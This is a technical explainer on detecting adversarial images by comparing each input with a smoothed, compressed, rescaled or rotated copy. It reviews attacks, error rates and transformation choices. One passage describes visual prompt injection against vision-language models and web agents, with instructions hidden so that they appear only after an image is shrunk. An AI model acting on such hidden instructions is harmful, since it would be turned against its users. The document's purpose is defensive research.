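# Detecting adversarial images by comparing them with a transformed copy

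## What the detector does and which attacks it is meant to catch

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "sheep" and "wolf". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person notices nothing unusual. One way to protect a classifier is to add a separate detector without changing the classifier itself. A common type of detector makes a processed copy of each incoming image, for instance by smoothing, compressing or rescaling it, and flags the image if the copy and the original differ too much. The detector can compare the pixels of the two images, the classifier's confidence on each, or the labels it predicts for them.

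### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

The network's layers turn these numbers into one raw score per class, known as a logit, and a final operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits of an image x and F(x) for the softmax output. For class i that output is

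F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

so every class gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest number, and that number is the classifier's confidence. Suppose the logits for sheep, goat and dog are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "sheep" with a confidence of 0.84. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 2.

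### Adversarial perturbations and three ways to make them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change, called an adversarial perturbation, that made the network give a wrong label. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

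These perturbations are effective because of their pattern much more than their size. Szegedy and colleagues also covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the changes to those were far fainter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then shifting every value by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. With 150,000 values, shifts that are individually too small to see add up to a large change in the score, while random shifts mostly cancel out.

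The ε in that argument is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. Any number of values may change. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) still uses that figure. Some attacks instead measure the perturbation by its overall Euclidean length (the L2 norm) or by the number of pixels it changes (L0). All of these measures only approximate what a person would notice.

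Three attacks turn up in almost every test of a detector. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, works out for each pixel value which direction of change would increase the classifier's error, and then moves all of them by ε at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is for the true label y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only the gradient of the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen wrong label, instead of working within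 a fixed limit. Its setting κ controls how far the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others, so an attacker can require the classifier to be confident in its mistake.

The attacks differ in speed and strength. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran them on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and fooled the classifier on 85% of them. The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner took about ten seconds per image and fooled it on all of them, with perturbations a third as large in L2 length. They also tested a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Its average confidence was 75% on ordinary photographs and 99.7% on images from an iterated version of FGSM that is very close to PGD, so a detector cannot rely on low classifier confidence alone to catch attacks.

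Keeping the classifier secret doesn't help much either, because a perturbation computed on one network often fools another trained separately by someone else. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) notes that a decade of new architectures has not removed the weakness.

Another kind of attack targets the resizing step. Most classifiers accept only small images of a fixed size, so the system shrinks each upload first. In an image-scaling attack, the altered picture turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a sheep that shrinks into a photograph of a wolf. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but nothing about the classifier. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies a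 related idea to models that process both images and text, by hiding written instructions that the model can read only after heavy shrinking.

### The detector in five steps

The detectors vary in their details, but nearly all of them follow the same sequence.

1. An image x arrives.
2. The detector applies a fixed transformation T and obtains the processed copy T(x).
3. It computes a difference score from x and T(x).
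4. It compares the score with a threshold chosen in advance.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the system responds to the alarm.

Say the classifier labels a photograph "ostrich" with a confidence of 0.95, but gives "ostrich" only 0.30 for a smoothed copy. The confidence drop is 0.65, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 raises an alarm. If the top class for the smoothed copy is "bus", there is also a label flip.

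For this to work, the transformation must change the classifier's prediction a lot on adversarial images and leave it unchanged on ordinary ones, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) state in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. There is some reason to expect both properties, because the attacker has tuned the perturbation to exact pixel values, which processing disturbs, whereas the shape of a real ostrich survives a little blurring. A recent medical example is *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which adds a few percent of random noise to a radiological image and computes a score by comparing the model's predictions before and after. One has to measure whether a given transformation has both properties, since a blur strong enough to wipe out every perturbation will also ruin some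 ordinary photographs.

The response to an alarm depends on the setting. Xu and colleagues mention rejecting the input, alerting the user, and sending an autonomous drone back to its base. They also point out that an attacker who queries an online classifier may need many attempts before one works, so an operator who can detect the failed attempts can block that client before one succeeds.

### Scores from pixels and scores from predictions

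The difference score in step 3 can be pixel-only or prediction-based. A pixel-only score compares x and T(x) as images, without running the classifier. A prediction-based score compares the classifier's outputs for x and T(x). This choice largely determines which attacks the detector can catch.

An adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most eight levels. Blurring an ordinary photograph can shift the values along a sharp edge, such as between a dark roof and a bright sky, by fifty levels or more, so the perturbation is easy to miss when comparing pixels. But the attacker chose the perturbation to change the model's prediction, and the prediction may well change back when the blur disturbs the pattern.

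Image-scaling attacks are nearly the reverse. If the system shrinks the sheep picture and enlarges it again, the result shows a wolf, and its pixels differ from the original's almost everywhere. But the classifier receives only the shrunken image, which really is a picture of a wolf, and classifies it correctly. The image will probably still show a wolf after some smoothing, so a detector that compares predictions will find very little if it starts from the shrunken image. It might catch the attack only if it makes its processed copy from the full-size upload, before the resizing.

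The division is not absolute. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes a detector that uses neither a classifier nor a processed copy and measures only how much fine, grainy variation the image contains. On a single standard test photograph, of peppers, with a budget of 16/255 (twice the budget above), the measure was 4.1 to 5.0 times higher than on the clean image for FGSM and 1.9 to 2.2 times higher for PGD. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed the measure by less than 1%, so the detector responds to the graininess these attacks leave, not to adversarial images in general.

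### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong by flagging a clean image or by letting an adversarial one through. By convention "positive" means "flagged as adversarial". Here are invented counts for a test on 1,000 images of each kind:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Adversarial images | 850 (true positives) | 150 (false negatives) | 1,000 |

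The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial images that it passes as clean, here 150 of 1,000, or 15%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, here the remaining 85%. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

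Some papers use other names for the error rates. Kim and colleagues, for instance, report a "false acceptance rate" and a "false rejection rate", which refer to accepting or rejecting the image. A false acceptance is therefore a missed attack (a false negative), and a false rejection is a clean image flagged as an attack (a false positive).

Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.3 catches every attack but flags one clean image in three. A threshold of 0.55 flags no clean images but misses one attack in three. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel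 (2017) more usefully interpret it as the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and in most real systems attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are adversarial, the rates in the table give 85 true alarms and 4,995 false ones.

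### Attackers who ignore the detector and attackers who know it

All of these rates also depend on what the attacker knows. A static attack targets the classifier without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to evade it as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that a detector exists, which is the static case. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector, and so builds a substitute to practise on. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's design and all its parameters.

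An adaptive attack keeps the same budget and step-by-step search but adds a second term to the quantity being optimised. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, reward a perturbation for raising the classifier's error and penalise it for making the detector more likely to flag the image, with a weight on each term. The two aims can conflict, since an image that evades the detector may no longer fool the classifier. The relevant measure is therefore joint success, the share of attack images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through.

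Zhao and colleagues built a detector for their hidden-instruction attack that checks whether the model's reading stays consistent across image sizes. It cut the success rate of static attacks from 61.4% to 24.3%, and of attacks adapted to the detector from 42.5% to 15.0%, without rejecting any of the clean control images. The adaptive attacks probably had the lower success rate because they had only one round to adjust, so the adaptive test may be too weak to be informative. An attacker who knows about the detector can still send the static images, which makes 24.3% the safer figure to use.

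### Where the method came from

Serious work on detection began in 2016 and 2017, after several attempts to make classifiers robust had disappointed. Hendrycks and Gimpel first posted their paper in August 2016, and the March 2017 revision includes a detector that already compares an image with a copy. A small network redraws a handwritten digit using the classifier's logits, and the score is the average pixel difference between the two. The detector's AUROC was 96.2%. Xu and colleagues sorted the other early proposals into three types: checking for unusual statistics in the image or in the network's internal activity, training a second network on known attacks, and checking for disagreement between several predictions on the same input.

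Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, belongs with the last of these. It made its processed copies by reducing the number of colour levels and by smoothing, off-the-shelf operations that need no training, and it caught 85% to 98% of static attacks at a false-positive rate of around 5%. It needed little computation, left the classifier untouched, and made comparison with a processed copy a standard method. Xu and colleagues posted it in April 2017. Within weeks, Carlini and Wagner had built attacks that evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from the first seven papers on the subject. Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but Xu and colleagues wrote that its robustness to adaptive attackers needed further study. Five years later, Liu and colleagues used the same design as their baseline, tried many transformations in it, and found none that worked against every attack.

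## Choosing the transformation

A transformation has to change the classifier's predictions on adversarial images but not on clean ones. These aims conflict, and the best compromise depends on the attack, the classifier and the images.

### Why a small change can be enough

Tian, Yang and Cai argue in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation* (2018) that an attack targets the positions where small changes do most to push the image across the boundary between two classes, and that rotating or shifting the image disrupts this effect. For *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019), Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues rotated photographs by only half a degree. The classifier's confidence in its original label changed by an average of 0.5 percentage points on clean images and 33 points on FGSM images. In one case,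 its confidence in "submarine" fell from 73% to 13%, and the label became "carrier ship". However, confidence changed by less than 6 points on a quarter of the adversarial images, and by 56 points on one clean image.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, checked whether objects stay recognisable after mild processing. They gave 360 slightly altered pictures to a model that can interpret images, and it identified the original class every time. But in the classifiers they were studying, JPEG compression changed the label of more than a fifth of the clean images in one dataset, so a picture can cause a false alarm even when its object is still recognisable.

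### Rounding, smoothing and compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the detector multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. Four bits leave 16 levels, which lie 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker raises it to 126, it still becomes 119, so the rounding removes the change. But if the attacker raises it to 128, it becomes 136, so a change of 8 grows to 17. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns in general terms that a badly built transformation of this kind may enlarge the perturbation.

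The cost on clean images is small. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7% to 68.0% on ImageNet. Handwritten digits are almost black and white already, so even a single bit cost only 0.1 points. The benefit varied much more. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding brought back the correct label for 52% of attack images overall, but for only 5% of those from FGSM. (A detector has an easier job, since it needs the prediction to change, not to become correct.)

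A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. This removes isolated odd values and keeps edges fairly sharp, so it works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. Against the version of Carlini-Wagner that does this, a 2×2 median filter restored the correct label for 85% to 88% of CIFAR-10 images, while 4-bit rounding restored it for 7% to 10%. The filter also lowered clean accuracy more, to 89.3%. Gaussian smoothing takes a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels, which spreads an odd value around without discarding it and also softens edges. Non-local means averages patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart. It left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.2%, but restored only 53% of attack images across all the attacks, compared with 77% for the median filter.

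JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and stores the fine ones with the least precision. It therefore removes faint, fine-grained variation, the kind that makes up many perturbations. At low quality it also leaves visible blocks. Xu and colleagues cite an early experiment in which even a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255.

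A more recent detector, from *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025), uses the related JPEG2000 format. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of about 5/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 62.7% of images correctly, and a second network trained on compressed images classified 81.6% correctly. Some of that gain may come from switching networks rather than from compression, because a perturbation made for one network often works less well on another.

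Shrinking an image and enlarging it again discards any detail too fine for the smaller grid. This can remove the perturbation, but also thin lines, small objects and the texture of fur or fabric.

### Flips, shifts and rotations

Shifts, flips and rotations remove almost nothing from the image. They move or mirror the perturbation, so the network responds to it differently from how the attacker calculated. They cause problems where position or orientation matters. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a classifier trained on few upside-down cars may well mislabel one.

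Tian and colleagues made 45 copies of each image by combining nine shifts of up to two pixels with five rotation angles, which went up to 30° for handwritten digits and 50° for CIFAR-10. They fed the logits for all the copies, 450 numbers per image, into a small neural network trained to separate clean from adversarial images. The network detected nearly 99% of static Carlini-Wagner attacks. A detector trained only on those attacks also detected 97% to 99.9% of images from FGSM and its iterated version. However, Tian and colleagues first removed every image that the classifier got wrong without an attack, which probably excluded some of the clean images that the detector was most likely to flag.

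A much simpler design does nearly as well. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) uses a single transformed copy and measures how far the softmax output moves, without training a detector. Against static, untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on three classifiers, a horizontal flip gave AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, zooming in by 5% gave 0.93 to 0.97, and changing the brightness curve gave 0.91 to 0.95. The choice among these three transformations therefore makes little difference against this attack.

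Flips can still work when the classifier saw flipped images during training, as most do. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flips and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the method rejected errors. Their explanation is that such training encourages the network to label each version correctly, which doesn't require it to give both versions the same output.

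Changing the transformation didn't protect the basic detector against attacks designed to evade it. These attacks got 97% of the images past the zoom version, 100% past the flip version and 93% past a version that shifted the image by half a pixel.

In a third approach, Mekala and colleagues applied each transformation in 60 steps of increasing strength. Their classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into 15 sea-related classes, such as lighthouses and submarines. They measured the average change in the classifier's confidence on clean images at each step, and flagged a new image if its change exceeded that average by 1.5 standard deviations at any step. They tested the method on 2,000 unseen images, half of them altered by FGSM with a budget of about 2.5/255. Shifts caught 93.7% of attacks, shears (which slant the image) 90%, shrinking 85.3% and rotations 79.3%. The reported false-positive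 rate was 3% for rotations and zero for the other three.

Those zeros are hard to trust. Mekala and colleagues set the limits for shifts from data in which one clean image changed by 75 points at a step where the limit works out at about 11. A detector that checks 60 such limits should raise at least a few false alarms. They also tested the detector only on FGSM, one of the weaker attacks.

### Learned denoisers

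A detector can replace the fixed filter with a neural network that has learned what clean images look like. MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter description and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on clean images rebuilds similar images well, but its short description has little room for an unusual perturbation. According to Liu and colleagues, MagNet checked both how far the rebuilt image differed from the input and how far the classifier's predictions on the two differed. Unlike rounding and smoothing, this method needs training, and the autoencoder has to suit the kind of image the system will receive.

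Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. The method adds random noise to the image until the noise swamps the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step, ideally recovering the picture as it was before the attack. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) explains that as the noise increases, noisy adversarial images become harder to tell from noisy clean ones, so the denoiser is more likely to produce a clean image. But the noise also covers up real content, which lowers accuracy on clean images. According to *NADD* (2026), too much noise can make the denoiser lose the picture's original content and rebuild it as a member of another class. A detector would then register a label change on a clean image.

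One version of Collaert and colleagues' method avoids the added noise by using a network trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. This version fully preserved clean accuracy when the attacker did not know about it, but it works best against the kinds of attack used in training.

The size of the rebuilding error can itself serve as the score. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports AUROCs of 0.99 to 1 for five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, because the diffusion model rebuilt clean images more accurately than adversarial ones. The diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same data in that experiment. An unusual but unaltered photograph might also be hard to rebuild. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passes every image through a diffusion model and trains a second classifier to recognise which of the results came from attacks, without comparing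 them with the originals. Training this classifier requires examples of known attacks.

Learned denoisers also make pixel comparisons harder to interpret. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that Gaussian smoothing and JPEG change clean images only slightly, whereas diffusion models make noticeable, structured changes to them. A large pixel difference may therefore come from the denoiser rather than an attacker.

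### A side-by-side test

Liu and colleagues tested the fixed transformations under the same conditions. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does. The perturbation budget for FGSM and BIM was 0.1, or about 26/255. The score was again how much the softmax output changed. Each detection rate below comes from 120 test images, and each false-positive rate from 360.

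| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner caught | FGSM caught | BIM caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Median filter | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 100% | 68% | 56% | 18% |
| Removing the finest wave patterns | 98% | 84% | 13% | 8% |
| Shrinking to 80% and re-enlarging | 100% | 73% | 22% | 11% |
| Shift by one pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
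| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Vertical flip | 93% | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Rotation by 10° | 96% | 78% | 52% | 13% |
| Rotation by 30° | 93% | 83% | 79% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each transformation, so the rows have different false-positive rates and can't be strictly ranked. The differences between columns are clearer. Every transformation in the table catches Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that works and so usually leaves the image just inside the wrong class. BIM keeps changing the image until it reaches its budget, which moves the image so deep into the wrong class that mild processing doesn't bring it back.

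The earlier work by Tian et al. and Bahat et al. mainly used Carlini-Wagner, the most feared attack at the time. When the attacker ignores the detector, Carlini-Wagner is among the easiest attacks for this kind of detector to catch, so a high detection rate against it alone is weak evidence that a detector will also catch PGD.

### How strong the processing should be

A transformation that is too weak leaves the adversarial perturbation effective. Kalita and Singh added faint random noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 levels out of 255, and measured how well the stability of the prediction separated clean images from static PGD images. Across 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the AUROC was 0.58 for a perturbation budget of 2/255, 0.22 for 4/255 and 0.06 for 8/255. An AUROC below 0.5 means that predictions tended to be more stable on the adversarial images than on the clean ones. A strong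 attack produces such high confidence in the wrong label that faint noise can't change the prediction, while some clean images are close enough to a decision boundary that their predictions do change. When rotation, blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast were added to the noise, the AUROCs for the same three budgets were 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73.

If the processing is too strong, it changes predictions on clean images as well. In the test by Liu and colleagues, increasing the rotation from 10° to 30° raised BIM detection from 52% to 79%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 13% to 27%. Sometimes stronger processing brings almost no benefit. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the median filter's window on ImageNet from 2×2 to 3×3, clean accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.1%. The larger filter restored more FGSM images (33%, up from 22%) but fewer Carlini-Wagner images,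 and the overall share of adversarial images restored fell from 68% to 67%.

How much a transformation changes the pixels doesn't show how strong it is. Kalita and Singh measured the pixel change and the share of clean images whose label flipped, using four convolutional networks on four datasets. The pixel distance in the table is the Euclidean distance after resizing to the network's input size.

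| Operation | Pixel distance, CIFAR-10 | Labels flipped, CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide) | STL-10 photographs (96 pixels) | Intel-Scene photographs (150 pixels) | OCTMNIST retinal scans (28 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ×1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Contrast ×1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
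| Blur, 3×3 | 5.5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Faint noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed pixel values half as much as brightening did, yet flipped almost eight times as many predicted labels. A network can easily be robust to uniform brightening, but JPEG alters edges and textures. It also compresses images in blocks, and a 32-pixel-wide image is only four blocks across, so each block covers a large part of the object. A detector that flagged every image whose label flipped under JPEG would wrongly flag more than one in five clean CIFAR-10 images.

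The ranking doesn't carry over to other images. On the retinal scans, JPEG compression flipped almost no labels, while faint noise flipped 21.9%. A 2° rotation left the scans unchanged, because it moves each pixel of such a small image by less than the half pixel needed to reach a new position. Flip rates also depend on the classifier. Kalita and Singh used four networks that had learned their features from ImageNet, and retrained only the final layer for each dataset. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from the start gave more stable predictions. Anyone building a detector therefore has to measure flip rates with the actual classifier, on the kind of image it will receive.

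Kalita and Singh also applied all six operations at five strengths and used the stability of the prediction to find the classifier's mistakes on clean images. The AUROC fell from 0.90 at the mildest setting to 0.76 at the strongest. The test included no attacks, so it doesn't prove that the mildest setting is best for detecting them, but it does show that strong processing makes correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart. The strength can also vary from image to image. The 2021 review describes a detector by Liang and colleagues that sets it from the image's entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are.

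The strength of a filter also depends on whether the system applies it before or after resizing the image. A 3×3 window spans about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about a seventy-fifth once the system has enlarged the image to 224 pixels. Whatever the transformation, the comparison must include the image as the model receives it, because some attack images change only during preprocessing.

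### What several copies add

Because each transformation misses some attacks, a detector can combine several. Liu and colleagues used nine, including noise, smoothing, rounding, a flip and a rotation, and trained a small network on the nine scores. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation and 0.58 for the worst. It caught 94% of the attacks, and the precision they report implies a false-positive rate of roughly 8%. The flip contributed most to recognising attacks and rounding contributed least. They trained and tested the network on the same three attacks, so it might do less well against a new one.

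Bahat and colleagues, however, gained nothing from averaging several copies or taking the largest score. The two results are consistent, because they tested against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which each of their transformations already caught. Extra copies help when each catches attacks the others miss, but they always add computation.

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) measured how far filtering an image moved the "fake" logit of classifiers that label images as real or fake. With the most responsive classifier, a 3×3 median filter alone gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.98 on four groups of adversarial images. Adding a 5×5 median filter, Gaussian smoothing and 4-bit rounding raised these by at most 0.02.

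The extra copies improved detection more after Kim, Kim and Woo compressed the images at JPEG quality 80. The single filter then had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 for the combination. The 5×5 median became the most useful filter, presumably because compression had already removed the finest detail. The result also depended heavily on the classifier. With the 3×3 filter on uncompressed images, AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.91 across five other classifiers built on the same pretrained network but adapted in different ways.

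Comparing more transformed copies doesn't make up for unrepresentative test images. Kim, Kim and Woo first tried a detector that passed three cropped copies through eight classifiers. It had an AUROC of 0.98 in a pilot, but on the full test set of the competition they had entered, it raised false alarms on 87% of images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and on 7% of those at 90 or above. Ordinary uploads have often been compressed as JPEGs several times, so clean test images need to have been compressed in the same way.

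Using several copies also makes it possible to compare the copies with each other. *ATAC* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It makes a few altered copies of each image and records the direction in which each one shifts the model's internal description of the image. The directions scatter for a clean image and largely agree for an adversarial one, perhaps because every copy partly reverses the shift caused by the attack. The AUROC was close to 1. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses agreement between random copies to decide how far to trust a prediction. Each copy goes through up to three operations, and at least one must smooth the image or remove its finest patterns. This keeps the perturbation from surviving intact, as it did under faint noise in the tests by Kalita and Singh.

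Randomness also makes the copies harder for an attacker to anticipate. When Tian and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of its 45 fixed copies, the detector caught almost none of the attacks. They then varied each rotation angle at random by up to 5°. Detection of static attacks fell slightly, but the detector now caught 85% of informed attacks on handwritten digits at the lowest confidence setting. When the attacker knew the exact angles the detector would use, the detection rate fell back to zero.

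## Measuring how much the pixels change: SSIM, squared error and block-wise differences

After making the processed copy, the detector measures how much the copy differs from the input. The usual pixel-only measures are mean squared error (MSE), peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). All three come from image processing, where engineers use them to judge how much compression or transmission has damaged a picture.

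Pixel scores are meaningful only if the copy lines up with the input. A horizontal flip changes almost every pixel of a clean photograph. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) notes that measures like SSIM also work poorly under shifts and rotations. The detector therefore has to make the copy by smoothing, rounding, compression or a learned denoiser, or undo the shift or flip before comparing.

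### Squared error and PSNR

For two images x and y with N pixel values each,

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Because of the squaring, a single value that is off by 20 counts as much as a hundred values that are off by 2. PSNR expresses the same quantity in decibels:

PSNR(x, y) = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE(x, y))

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, which is 255 for 8-bit images. An MSE of 4 then gives a PSNR of 42.1 dB, and every tenfold rise in MSE lowers the PSNR by 10 dB. Two identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR. For a single pair of images, each measure can be calculated from the other, so any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

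The pixel scale matters when comparing published MSE values. An MSE computed on pixel values from 0 to 1 is 65,025 times smaller than one computed on values from 0 to 255, so an error of 0.001 in one paper can equal an error of about 65 in another.

### How SSIM works

Mean squared error (MSE) measures the size of the changes but not their pattern. Hameed and György show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 whose L2 distances from the original are almost the same, 2.69 and 2.67. One is nearly destroyed (SSIM 0.39), while a person can easily read the other (SSIM 0.58).

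SSIM compares two images, or two small regions, by brightness, contrast and structure. In its usual form the last two merge into one factor:

SSIM(x, y) = [2·μ(x)·μ(y) + C₁] / [μ(x)² + μ(y)² + C₁] × [2·cov(x, y) + C₂] / [σ²(x) + σ²(y) + C₂]

Here μ is the mean pixel value and σ² is the variance. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if the two regions get lighter and darker in the same places. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. SSIM equals 1 only if the regions are identical, and it can be negative if light and dark have swapped places.

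The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero in black or perfectly flat regions. The standard values are (0.01·L)² and (0.03·L)², where L is the pixel range, which gives 6.5025 and 58.5225 for 8-bit images. A program that scales its pixels to the range 0 to 1 but keeps the 8-bit constants will give nearly every pair of images an SSIM close to 1, because the constants are much larger than the variances.

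An SSIM program normally computes this value in a small window, moves the window across the image one pixel at a time, and averages the results. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) gives the standard window as 11 by 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5) that are largest at the centre. For colour images, Hameed and György compute SSIM separately for red, green and blue and take the average. The window spans a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel image, so a threshold chosen for one image size may not suit the other.

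The difference between MSE and SSIM shows up in blocks of just four pixels. Compare (100, 110, 120, 130) with (102, 108, 122, 128). Every value differs by 2, so the MSE is 4. Both means are 115, which makes the brightness factor 1. The variances are 125 and 109 and the covariance is 115, so

SSIM = (230 + 58.5) / (125 + 109 + 58.5) ≈ 0.986

Now compare a flat block, (115, 115, 115, 115), with (117, 113, 117, 113). The MSE is again 4. But the variances are 0 and 4 and the covariance is 0, so

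SSIM = 58.5 / (4 + 58.5) ≈ 0.936

The noise is small compared with the gradient in the first block, but it is the only variation in the second. SSIM therefore falls more when noise is added to flat regions such as sky or painted walls, where people also notice it most. A uniform change in brightness barely lowers SSIM. Adding 2 to every value of the first block again gives an MSE of 4, but an SSIM of 0.9999.

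### Which direction is suspicious

A large difference between the input and its transformed copy is suspicious, so the detector flags images with a high MSE, a low PSNR or a low SSIM. Switching between these metrics makes it easy to get the sign wrong. If a program mistakenly treats high SSIM as suspicious, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 will appear to have one of 0.1.

SSIM falls as two images become less similar, so some authors use a dissimilarity such as 1 − SSIM, which rises instead. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* uses such an "SSIM distance" and caps it at 0.3 for CIFAR-10. A reader who mistook this for a cap on SSIM itself would think the images had to be very different.

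### Scoring each block separately

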